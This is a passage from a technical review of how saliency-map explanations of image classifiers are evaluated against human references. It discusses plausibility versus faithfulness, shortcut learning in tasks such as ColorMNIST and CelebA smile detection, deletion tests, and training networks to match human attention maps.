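This is a weighted average, so it lies between m and h. More plausible maps raise a, which moves the team towards the model's accuracy but never past it. To do better than either alone, doctors have to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their errors are unrelated. A doctor who accepts 95% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice reaches about 94%.

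The main question is therefore whether plausibility tracks correctness. Jin and colleagues infer that it does not, because its definition doesn't include correctness. But a measurement can track something that its definition leaves out, as body temperature tracks infection. If a network tends to make wrong predictions when it relies on the background, and its maps are faithful, low overlap will accompany those predictions and help doctors spot them. Jin and colleagues accept this use and recommend testing how well plausibility separates right predictions from wrong ones. They object to maximising plausibility for its own sake.

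Two analyses by Jin and colleagues are relevant to the example. One re-examines a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 scans each. For each scan, they gave an initial grade, saw the model's grade and a saliency map, and then gave a final grade. They also rated how closely the map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when their final grade agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it did not. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, Jin and colleagues estimate that a plausible map raised agreement with the model from 77% to 94%. That may overstate the effect, because a surgeon who had already reached the model's grade could have rated the map higher because of that.

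The other analysis compares 16 saliency methods on five brain-tumour networks with a mean accuracy of 89%. Plausibility was the share of a map's important features that lay inside the tumour outline. Jin and colleagues called a map misleading if its plausibility was more than 0.75 above the probability the model gave to the correct grade. Methods with higher average plausibility tended to produce a larger share of misleading maps (rank correlation 0.84).

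Part of this correlation follows from how misleading maps are defined. A map counts as misleading only if its plausibility is above 0.75, so a method that placed its highlights at random would produce hardly any misleading maps and no useful ones. The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness. Jin and colleagues saw the same tendency among five methods with similar faithfulness, but five are too few for a statistical test.

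### Reasons for using plausibility

Jin and colleagues list eight reasons for the opposing view and answer each one.

| Reason to use plausibility | Their answer |
|---|---|
| People judge each other's explanations this way | An explanation method has to find a model's faults, and grading it on agreeableness discourages that |
| Explanation methods imitate human explanations | The ground truth is the model's own process |
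| Plausible explanations go with better predictions | Selecting methods for plausibility does not preserve this link |
| Plausible explanations show that the model has learned the features people use | This is a reason to train models on those features, not to choose a saliency method by its score |
| They make the model transparent | Transparency depends on faithfulness |
| They increase trust | Users should trust right predictions more and wrong ones less |
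| Trust improves joint performance | The team can't beat its better member unless plausibility tracks correctness |
| They are easier to understand | They are, but an unfamiliar feature can also be understandable if a caption describes it |

In an example about understanding, a model tells bees from flies. Most viewers make little sense of a mask over an unexpected part of the insect. They can understand the same mask once a line of text identifies the feature it marks, even though its overlap with the human annotation is no higher.

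Defenders of human references can also reply that faults in models generally don't rule out a human reference for a particular model. If separate tests show that a network depends only on the tumour in a scan, then the tumour outline is a fair standard for its saliency maps. Such a network belongs in the top two rows of Wang and Wang's table, where a faithful map scores high and an unfaithful one scores low. Jin and colleagues' premise shows that researchers need this evidence before they use the outline, and most benchmarks don't supply it.

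Explanations also have to be understood by people, so exposing faults is only part of their purpose. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people can use a map that is known to be right. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves with a highlighted stretch and had to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. The AI's answer depended on whether the curve had a peak or a valley at one particular place. When the highlight was exactly on that place, participants predicted 69% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and many of them stayed near chance. Evidently, people can struggle to use even a faithful map, so a test of faithfulness can't replace a test with people.

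The same experiment supports Jin and colleagues' view that faithfulness comes first. When only 70% of the highlight covered the right place, accuracy fell to 54%. Baer and colleagues used artificial curves so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. With photographs, people might recognise the object and guess the answer whatever the map showed.

The claim that plausibility rewards concealment holds when the score is used to choose an explanation method. A developer who uses the score to choose or train a model instead rewards reliance on the marked region, which Jin and colleagues consider legitimate. Even a researcher choosing between methods could first discard the unfaithful ones and then prefer the more plausible of the rest. Two maps that both describe the model accurately can't differ much on how heavily it relied on the snow. This approach depends on how well the available tests measure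 faithfulness.

### The mask as a reference for the model

Human explanations may still be a reference for judging the model, even if they are not ground truth for a saliency method. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) argue that comparing saliency maps with human masks mainly evaluates the model. They are responding to a chest X-ray study that reported low agreement between saliency maps and radiologists' outlines. On their view, a saliency method that highlights the wrong part of a lung may be correctly showing what the network used, and the low score then reflects the network's behavior rather than an error in the method.

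Their demonstration uses a network that detects lung conditions on chest X-rays. They trained two further versions of it by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = classification loss + α × average squared difference between map and mask

Here α sets the weight of the penalty, and the map comes from Grad-CAM. One version used the radiologists' masks, which pushed the maps into the marked regions, and the other used the same masks with 0 and 1 swapped, which pushed the maps out of those regions. The table gives each version's hit rate in the pointing game and its AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The two conditions are atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and enlarged cardiomediastinum (widening of the central part of the chest).

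| Version | Atelectasis: AUC | Atelectasis: hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Maps pushed into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Maps pushed out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The saliency method and the masks were the same throughout, so the change in hit rate for enlarged cardiomediastinum, from 0.00 to 0.93, comes from the networks. If a benchmark ranked Grad-CAM by its hit rate, Grad-CAM would appear excellent or useless depending on which network it was used to explain.

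The networks may still have relied on the same parts of the lung, because the penalty acts on the map, and a network can learn to produce a different map while still using the same features. The nearly equal AUCs are compatible with this. Baniecki and colleagues point out that training can change an explanation method's output without any drop in performance, and they usually describe the score as a property of the "model–explanation pipeline", meaning the two together. Their experiment supports that description better than the stronger claim that comparison with the mask mainly evaluates the model.

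The same pattern appeared in some of the 12 pairings of network and saliency method tested next. For one transformer paired with SmoothGrad, the average AUC was 0.724 after training towards the masks and 0.723 after training away from them, but the share of top-ranked pixels inside the mask differed by 0.24.

### Two causes of a low score

A low score can come from a bad model or an inaccurate saliency map, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that people looking at an unexpected map can't tell which is the cause. A developer should retrain the model in the first case and replace the saliency method in the second.

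How often a low score indicates a bad model depends on how often the saliency maps are wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 models rely on the background, and that the saliency method is faithful for 70% of models of either kind. Of the 80 models that don't rely on the background, 24 get a low score because their maps are wrong. Of the 20 that do, 14 get a low score from a faithful map, and perhaps half of the remaining 6 get one by accident. Only 17 of the 41 low scores then belong to models that rely on the background. This hypothetical example shows that a moderately unreliable saliency method can make most of the warnings false.

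The survey of 195 ImageNet classifiers by Bang and colleagues shows how much the choice of map can matter. Models' average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 for plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 for Grad-CAM, so a score of 0.18 would be near the top of the first range and near the bottom of the second. Some of the gap may come from the different thresholds for the two kinds of map, and some from the choice of models, since they ran Grad-CAM only on the 150 with convolutional layers.

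Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but their gradient maps are also blockier, so a developer could not tell from these scores whether transformers rely more on background.

The rank correlation of 0.90 between IoU and the pointing game offers limited reassurance, because both scores use the same maps and an error in the maps would affect both. It would be more relevant to compare the rankings from plain gradients with those from Grad-CAM.

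To tell a bad model from a bad map, researchers need evidence about the model that doesn't come from the agreement score.

### Planted features

One approach is to build a model that uses a known feature. Researchers plant the feature in the data or in the model, as Bang and colleagues did with coloured squares beside handwritten digits, and confirm that the model depends on it. If a saliency map then misses the feature, the map is wrong about what the model used.

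Wang and Wang modified a linear classifier for handwritten digits. The classifier scores each class by adding up the contributions of all the pixels, where each contribution is the pixel's value times a weight for that class. A map of these contributions is therefore faithful by construction. Wang and Wang raised the weight of the top-left pixel by the same amount for all ten digits, until it contributed more than any other pixel. Every class score rose equally, so the predictions stayed the same.

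| Model | Accuracy | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.51% | 100% |
| With the planted pixel | 79.51% | 0% |

A perfectly faithful map can therefore score zero. But the example is weaker evidence against the pointing game than it seems, because the planted pixel adds the same amount to "7" as to "1" and so doesn't affect which digit the model predicts. A map of what favoured "7" over "1" would leave the pixel out and might still peak on the digit. A model that relied on a corner pixel to choose between digits would provide stronger evidence.

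Planted features also have limits. Baer and colleagues note that high accuracy on artificial data does not guarantee that the model uses the planted feature. Researchers have to check by removing the feature and seeing whether accuracy falls. A saliency method that finds a coloured square may still fail on a network that combines hundreds of faint cues in a mammogram.

### Deletion and insertion tests

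A developer can run deletion and insertion tests directly on the model they want to judge. In a deletion test, the researcher removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few per cent at a time, and records the model's accuracy after each step. If those pixels matter to the model, accuracy should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels, which should make accuracy rise quickly if they matter.

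Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, ran both tests on 5,000 small photographs, with six saliency methods and three networks. They removed or restored pixels in steps of 5%, up to 45% of the image, and filled the gaps with the average colour. Grad-CAM ranked first in the insertion test for all three networks, but last in the deletion test for two and second to last for the other. On the standard network, it did worse than random pixels at deletion and was the only method to beat them at insertion. They took the Grad-CAM maps from the network's first layer instead of the usual last convolutional layer, so the result may not hold for ordinary Grad-CAM maps.

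The contradiction probably arises because removing pixels creates pictures unlike those the network was trained on, which may lower its accuracy whether or not the missing pixels were important. Wang and Wang found evidence of this on ImageNet, where removing pixels at random initially lowered a network's class score faster than removing the ones Grad-CAM ranked highest. Random removal leaves thousands of scattered holes, while removing the highest-ranked pixels takes out one solid patch.

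They then separated the two effects by removing random pixels from the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered performance more than removing random pixels from the whole picture or removing the solid patch. Both where the pixels are and how scattered they are affect the result, so a deletion test that compares a speckled gradient map with a smooth Grad-CAM map partly measures the maps' texture.

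To avoid the holes, Nielsen and colleagues propose repeatedly adding a faint copy of the map to the picture and recording the loss of accuracy. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad ranked in the top two on all three networks. This test has a bias too. It makes small changes to pixel values, and a plain gradient shows where such changes affect the output most, so the test is likely to favour plain gradients.

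The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar situation for explanations of text. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so each test of faithfulness relies on its own assumptions. Conclusions vary with the task and the model, and the thesis calls validating these tests an open problem.

When the agreement score is low, blanking out parts of the picture can help explain why. A researcher can blank out the region people marked in one copy and an equally large, solid part of the region the map highlights in another. If the prediction changes only when the highlighted part is removed, the model probably relies on something people did not mark. If it changes only when the marked region is removed, this suggests the map is inaccurate. If it changes in neither case, the picture may contain enough evidence elsewhere,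 and the test does not explain the low score.

### Checks with random weights

A trained network's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a randomised-weight check, the researcher replaces the weights with random numbers and makes the saliency map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network had learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this reasoning to saliency maps in 2018. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which discusses explanations in words, concludes more generally that a check must be able to refute an explanation. It also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, so the check's result should be a matter of degree too.

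An experiment by Wang and Wang allows a comparison of this kind, although they designed it to show how plausibility can mislead. They started with an untrained image network, VGG-16 with random weights, which labelled only 0.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly. They then altered each picture, too slightly for people to see, to steer the network towards the right label. Its accuracy rose to 99.96%, higher than the 72% that a trained VGG-16 reached on the original pictures.

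In their example pictures, Grad-CAM highlighted the objects precisely for the trained network but not for the untrained one. So the maps depended on the weights, as they should, though this is a judgement by eye on a few pictures. The untrained network's maps would also score badly against object masks. Those low scores would accurately reflect the model, because it got its answers from invisible changes to the pixels and had learned nothing about the objects.

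Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight pixels that the trained network does not use. Yet Dembinsky and colleagues found only 5 publications in the literature on evaluation methods that propose a version of the check, compared with the 119 on datasets of expected answers.

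## Why the right region does not show the right reason

If a saliency map is faithful and lies entirely within the reference mask, the network relies on the region that people marked. But the map doesn't show what information the network uses from that region, so an agreement score is most useful for detecting shortcuts outside it.

### Shortcuts outside the marked region

Bang and colleagues planted such a shortcut by adding a coloured square, 5 pixels wide, to the top-left corner of images of handwritten digits. In one version, the colour matched the digit, so every 0 had a red square and every 1 an orange one. In the other, the colours were random. The researchers trained a small network on each version and made plain-gradient maps for both networks.

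| Measurement | Network trained on random colours | Network trained on matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images with matching colours | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy on images with random colours | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Map peaks on the digit (matching colours) | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Map peaks on the square (random colours) | 0% | 93.7% |

A developer who had only the images with matching colours would choose the network that scores 99.6%, but the pointing game reveals the problem on those same images.

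The sound network's maps still peak outside the digit in 30% of images. They don't peak on the square, so most of these peaks probably fall on the black background, perhaps for a good reason. A gradient is large wherever a small change would alter the score, and filling the gaps on the left of a 3 would turn it into an 8. The mask contains only the white pixels, so a peak in one of those gaps counts as a miss.

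Bang and colleagues also studied a bias that already exists in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which smiles are more common among black-haired people than among blond ones. They exaggerated it to 100 to 1 in the training pictures and 10 to 1 in the test pictures. They then trained one network to recognise smiles on the biased data and another on balanced data. On the biased test pictures, the biased network was right 93.6% of the time and the balanced one 91.8%. On balanced test pictures, the biased network's accuracy fell to 66.2%. It was right for only 15% of black-haired people who weren't smiling and 47% of blond people who were, the two groups that were rare in its training data.

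The mask covered the mouth. Grad-CAM maps for the balanced network peaked there in 26.3% of pictures, while those for the biased network never did. Without that comparison, 26.3% would look like a bad result. The balanced network's maps also covered cheeks and eyes, which change when someone smiles, and Bang and colleagues suggest that the mask could include the whole face. But the biased network's maps often highlighted hair or an eyebrow, and an eyebrow reveals a person's hair colour. With a whole-face mask, a peak on the eyebrow would count as a hit.

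### Three sound classifiers with very different scores

Bang and colleagues then trained three copies of the smile classifier on the balanced data and compared the Grad-CAM maps with separate outlines of the facial features. The table shows how often each classifier's maps peaked inside each of four features.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Hair | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
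| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

If the mouth were the only reference, classifier B's hit rate of 0.2% would make it look almost as bad as the network that relied on hair colour, which scored 0%. Yet B learned from data in which hair colour didn't predict smiling, and its maps almost never peak on hair. The comparison is approximate, because the hair-colour experiment used a mouth region inferred from two recorded points, while B's used detailed outlines of facial features. Bang and colleagues scored A and B with the same outlines, so this difference can't explain the gap between them.

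The nose may be a useful cue for B, since a smile widens the nostrils and lifts the cheeks beside them. B may also use the mouth more than its score suggests, because Grad-CAM's grid typically has only 7 by 7 cells for this type of network, so the nose and upper lip can fall into the same cell. Bang and colleagues suggest that a classifier that doesn't depend on the mouth might suit settings where people wear face masks, although most masks also cover the nose.

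The skin outline has the opposite weakness. It is so large that all three classifiers score above 99%, and a classifier that relied on eyebrows would score about as well. Scoring each model against several acceptable masks would avoid penalizing classifier B, but it would still measure only where the evidence is.

### Shortcuts inside the object

A mask cannot reveal the coloured-square shortcut if the colour is on the digit itself instead of in the corner. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) demonstrates this with ColorMNIST, in which each number has its own colour during training and the colours change in the test. A simple network labelled 100% of the training images and 23% of the test images correctly. In the paper's example, the network classifies a zero as a nine because it has the colour that all nines had in training. The Grad-CAM map still highlights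 the zero, which is the region a mask would mark as relevant.

A map like this one scores well against a mask of the digit, even though the network relies on colour, as Bang and colleagues' biased network did. Redrawing the mask doesn't separate shape from colour, because a mask has one value per pixel and every pixel in the digit's shape also has the digit's colour.

Stammer and colleagues also tested whether training with masks removes such a shortcut. They used CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Scenes in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training and validation scenes but has a random colour in the test scenes. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the validation scenes and 70.3% on the test scenes. The researchers penalised the network during training whenever its Grad-CAM map departed from a mask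 of the relevant objects. In their examples the maps moved clearly onto those objects, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. On a version with seven classes and more complicated rules, the same training raised test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, so directing a network to the right objects can help when finding them is part of the difficulty.

Medical images can have the same problem. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained networks to ignore everything outside masks on chest X-rays. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out misleading features inside the mask. In one of their datasets, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital's collection. If that hospital's scans also had a different contrast, the difference would affect the heart as much as the shoulders.

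Some definitions leave out these shortcuts. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) divides the visual features a network can use into core attributes, which are always part of an object's definition, and spurious attributes, which tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. The bamboo behind a panda is spurious in this sense. The red of an apple fits neither category, because some apples are green and the colour isn't separate from the apple.

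Texture raises the same difficulty in ordinary photographs. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and convolutional networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, and the networks mostly by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the design favoured this result, because the texture also filled the background, which strengthened its signal for the networks, and participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes.

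Burgert and colleagues instead removed one property at a time from ordinary pictures and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They removed texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges. They removed overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape, such as the contour of an ear, by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. A standard network, ResNet50, kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, 83% without overall shape and 28% without local shape. The 20 human participants kept 76% of theirs without local shape.

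An outline of the object would not have revealed this difference, because fur, ears and silhouette all lie inside it. The size of the difference is less certain, because shuffling creates hard edges between the pieces that are absent from the training images, and these may cause some of the loss. A ResNet50 with more modern training kept 62%, which suggests that the weakness isn't inherent to the architecture.

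Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images depended most on colour, while those for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did. In a photograph of a skin lesion, colour can be a symptom or an effect of the camera, and the saliency map may highlight the lesion in either case.

### Confidence in fragments that people can't recognise

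A network can also use pixels in which people see nothing relevant. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for a minimal set of pixels S that satisfies

f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S blanked out, f is the probability the network gives its predicted class, and τ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. A program finds the set by blanking out pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the probability least.

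Carter and colleagues applied this method to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and kept the 5% of pixels that remained longest, about 51 per picture. One network correctly labelled 95.2% of the full pictures and 94.8% of these fragments. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the fragments averaged 19.2% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%. The researchers call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people see no meaningful features.

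The fragments look nothing like the training pictures, so the network's confidence in them could be an accident. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on fragments alone. The new networks classified fragments of unseen pictures with 95.0% accuracy, while networks trained on randomly chosen pixels reached 51.3%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns in the data.

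That conclusion may be too strong. The program kept the pixels that best supported the first network's prediction, so the choice of pixels may itself reveal the class, and the new networks could have learned to use that. The fragments also transferred badly to another network of the same design, trained on full pictures, which recognised only 25.8% of them. The experiment clearly shows that a few scattered pixels are enough for a particular network, but not that this network ignores the rest when the whole picture is available.

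Agreement scores can detect some of these cases. On ImageNet, the pixels needed for 90% confidence covered 9% of the picture on average and were often outside the object. For a pizza they were mainly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A faithful saliency map of those pixels would score badly. But if the scattered pixels were inside the object, the map would have a saliency coverage of 1 and count as a hit in the pointing game, even though nobody could recognise the object from them.

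### How much of the marked region a decision needs

Thomas Fel and colleagues, in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, distinguish where the important features are from how an observer uses them to make a decision. To test the latter, they used 200 ImageNet pictures, half of them of animals, for which they already had Clicktionary maps. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels ranked as important in the maps and put visual noise everywhere else. At each level, every picture showed the same number of pixels.

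The 199 participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal. Each person saw only one version of each picture, so nobody could recognise a sparse version from having seen a fuller one. The networks classified the same pictures, and a network's answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of its 1,000 classes was an animal. Plotting accuracy against the share of important pixels shown gives one curve for people and one for each network.

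The curves for people and a network can differ even when both rely entirely on the marked region, for example, if people are nearly always right with 10% of the important pixels and the network needs 40%. Fel and colleagues found such a difference for a standard vision transformer, which used the visible pixels less efficiently than people did to make correct decisions. BagNet33, the network whose curve came closest to people's, labels only 63% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

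BagNet33's curve is similar to the human one, but the model can't use the overall shape of an animal, because it adds up evidence from patches 33 pixels wide without regard to how they fit together. The correlation of its saliency maps with ClickMe maps was also only 22% of the correlation between two groups of people, compared with 38% for the best network. Two observers with similar curves need about the same amount of the marked region, but they may use different properties of it.

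The test's results also depend on the task and the pictures. People had to make one distinction, and a network could earn credit even if it mistook a cat for a lizard. The noise around the visible pixels was probably unfamiliar to the networks, which may have lowered their accuracy when few pixels were visible.

### References for parts and attributes

A more detailed reference can divide the object into parts, as the outlines of facial features do. A developer can then require a classifier to use the mouth and not just the face. But knowing which part a classifier used may not be enough to know its reason. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a network that estimates age. The network placed three people in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and the saliency maps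 for all three highlight the eyes. A developer who compared these maps with an eye mask would count all three as the same evidence, although a closer analysis suggests that the network used large irises for the child, the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows for the young adult, and wrinkles for the oldest person.

When a saliency map does not show why a model used a region, people may take the highlighted features to be the reason. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), saliency maps influenced participants to notice the highlighted features and suggest that they were important. The study warns that the maps may also lead people to give less weight to important attributes that are not highlighted.

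An attribute reference lists properties such as "large" and "cube" instead of pixels. Stammer and colleagues built a two-module network that works with such properties. One module turns the scene into a table of each object's shape, size, colour and material, and the other classifies the scene from that table. An explanation highlights entries in the table, and a person can respond that grey should not matter. When they gave the network the true class rules as feedback, its test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. With only the instruction to ignore grey, accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%.

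These gains depend on the table being correct and containing every attribute that matters. Stammer and colleagues trained the first module on similar scenes with labelled attributes, and assumed that its output was nearly perfect. Cubes and spheres have few attributes, but a radiologist would struggle to list every attribute that matters in a lung scan.

Researchers can also isolate the effect of a single attribute without rebuilding the network. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) produces a saliency map for each of several colours. For a blue traffic sign with a white arrow, the maps suggest that the network used the shape of the arrow and the colour of the area around it. The method would be well suited to checking models on ColorMNIST, but it covers only colour.

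### Concepts that people have to name

Concept-based methods start from patterns the network has learned, so nobody has to list the attributes beforehand. Achtibat and colleagues split a saliency map into separate maps for the network's channels, units that each respond to a particular kind of pattern. For each channel, they also show example pictures in which it contributed most to a prediction. An ordinary map for a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, highlighted its head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether their colour or shape mattered. The separate maps indicated red spots, black eyes and a dotted pattern on the body, with the dots contributing most.

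To compare these concepts with human reasons, someone has to say what each channel represents. Achtibat and colleagues chose names such as "red spot" based on their own interpretation of the examples. Another person might see a round shape in the same examples.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well 377 participants could interpret such features in six vision transformers. Participants studied nine example pictures with heatmaps and a synthetic picture that strongly activated the feature. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture, and others described it in words. The median click score ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks, where 50 is chance. Different people's descriptions of the same feature had a typical similarity of 0.43 to 0.52, on a measure where identical texts score 1.

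Participants were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, even though those features had the lowest agreement between descriptions and the lowest click score. A concept reference can therefore have the same reliability problem as an outline, except that people disagree about words instead of boundaries.

People do not necessarily prefer concept-based explanations to saliency maps. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024), 24 participants rated both, and saliency maps did better on most questions, including how easy they were to understand. These ratings measure how plausible people find an explanation, not whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning.

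### Counterfactual edits

A researcher can make a counterfactual edit, which changes one property of a picture and leaves the rest alone, and check whether the model's prediction changes. The reference is a list of edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. Recolouring a red 7 green should not change a digit classifier's answer. If it does, the classifier relies on colour. This test gives direct evidence about the network and exposes the ColorMNIST shortcut, which no mask can show. Bang and colleagues name counterfactual explanations as one way to measure a model's agreement with people without using saliency maps.

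The result is clear only if the edit changes nothing but the feature it targets. Burgert and colleagues checked their own edits for this. The smoothing filter they judged the best compromise left about 52% of the texture, by their measure, and removed about 20% of the shape. When accuracy falls after such an edit, the lost shape may be part of the reason.

Testing a model by editing images also requires somebody to think of the property to edit, whereas a mask can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, provided that the shortcut lies outside the marked region. Even when somebody thinks of the right property, an incomplete edit can hide the model's dependence on it. For example, a developer testing a smile classifier might recolour the hair in every photograph, find that the predictions hardly change, and miss a dependence on hair colour because the eyebrows kept their original colour.

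## Whether agreement with people goes with accuracy and robustness

A mask can't show what a model does with the marked region, but developers might still want high agreement if models that agree with people also work better on new images. The argument for expecting this starts from human vision:

1. People recognise objects well in unfamiliar conditions.
2. They manage this because of the features they rely on.
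3. A model that relies on the same features will therefore work well in unfamiliar conditions too.

People recognise everyday objects in conditions where many networks make mistakes, but they aren't good at every visual task. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people told computer-generated faces from real ones no better than chance. The gap has also narrowed for everyday objects. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which networks of very different designs matched or exceeded human performance after training on very large datasets.

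It is harder to show that people succeed because of the features they use. Most networks pass information in one direction, from pixels to label, while human vision also has feedback from later stages to earlier ones. People also move their eyes and draw on years of varied experience. Any of these differences could explain why people cope with unfamiliar conditions, and a network would not gain any of them by relying on the same pixels as people.

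The conclusion also assumes that using the same region means using the same features. The network that classified digits by their colour relied on the marked digit, but it failed when the colours changed.

Researchers therefore need to test the argument directly. They can compare existing models to see whether those that agree more with people also perform better, or train the same model with and without human annotations. Training experiments give stronger evidence because existing models also differ in design, size and training data.

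### The 2022 comparison of 84 networks

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* compared plain-gradient maps from 84 networks with ClickMe maps, in which players had painted the most informative parts of ImageNet pictures. The best match, DenseNet121, reached 38% of the agreement between groups of people. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, labelled 85.8% of pictures correctly but reached 22% agreement on the same scale, equal to the far less accurate BagNet33. Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Clicktionary maps and with the test in which people and networks looked for animals in partly hidden pictures.

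They also scored the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is brightest near the centre and stays the same whatever the picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks predicted where people would paint better than this average map did.

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the trade-off and consider them equally likely. Recent networks may have become better than people at ImageNet, perhaps by using evidence that people don't use, or some of the progress may come from shortcuts in ImageNet. Many ImageNet labels are wrong, so it is unclear whether beating people on them is an achievement. Accuracy on ImageNet can't separate the two explanations, because skill and shortcuts would both raise it. A better test would use pictures in which the usual shortcuts no longer predict the label. Superhuman skill would be the more likely explanation if the accurate networks kept their lead on these pictures,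 and shortcuts if they lost it.

The saliency method may also contribute to the trade-off. The 84 networks included ten vision transformers, whose blocky gradient maps tend to lower their scores. This can't explain all of it, since most of the networks, including ConvNeXt, were convolutional.

### Training a network to match human maps

In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) explains why he wanted to change the models themselves. In tests with users, saliency maps helped people find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One possible reason was that the models didn't reason like people, so even a good map of their reasoning would be hard to understand.

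The training method that he and his colleagues developed, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for every difference between the network's map and the human one. It works in six steps:

1. Compute the network's gradient map for a training picture and take the ClickMe map for the same picture.
2. Make a series of smaller, blurrier copies of both maps, so that the comparison covers broad regions as well as fine detail.
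3. Subtract each copy's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This removes differences in overall strength between the maps.
4. Set negative values to zero, so that only areas of above-average importance count.
5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each scale and add up the distances.
6. Add the usual classification loss and a penalty for large weights.

For example, if a map has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a pixel with the value 0.5 becomes 3. A pixel with the value 0.1 becomes −1 and then 0. The complete loss is

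total loss = λ₁ × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) + classification loss + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the maps at scale i, N is the number of scales, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Many ImageNet pictures have no ClickMe map, and the training leaves out the map penalty for those pictures.

Training a vision transformer this way raised its agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy on ImageNet by 4%. The convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0's agreement with people rose sharply too, but its accuracy hardly improved. The trade-off between accuracy and agreement is therefore not inevitable.

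The trained networks also became more like people in the animal test, although the loss did not reward this. That is evidence that training changed how the networks made decisions, not only what their maps looked like.

The source of the higher accuracy is less certain. Fel and colleagues checked that ResNet50 and VGG16 reached their published accuracy when trained on the same schedule without human maps. They don't report this check for the transformer, which benefited most, so part of its gain may come from the schedule. An additional penalty can also improve a network by keeping it from fitting quirks of the training data, whatever the maps contain. The test images came from ImageNet, so the gain doesn't show that the networks would be more robust on other kinds of images.

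### Agreement and transfer to new classes

Bang and colleagues tested whether agreement predicts how well a network's features work on a different task. They took the 195 ImageNet networks they had scored against object boxes and applied them to CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each network turned the photographs into lists of features, and a simple classifier learned the new classes from one labelled example of each. Bang and colleagues expected networks with higher agreement to do better, but found no correlation.

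They suggest that agreement may reveal biases in a network without predicting how well it generalises. Alternatively, CIFAR-100 may be too easy a test. Its pictures typically contain a single object and little else, so a network that depends on the background in ImageNet would have little opportunity to go wrong there.

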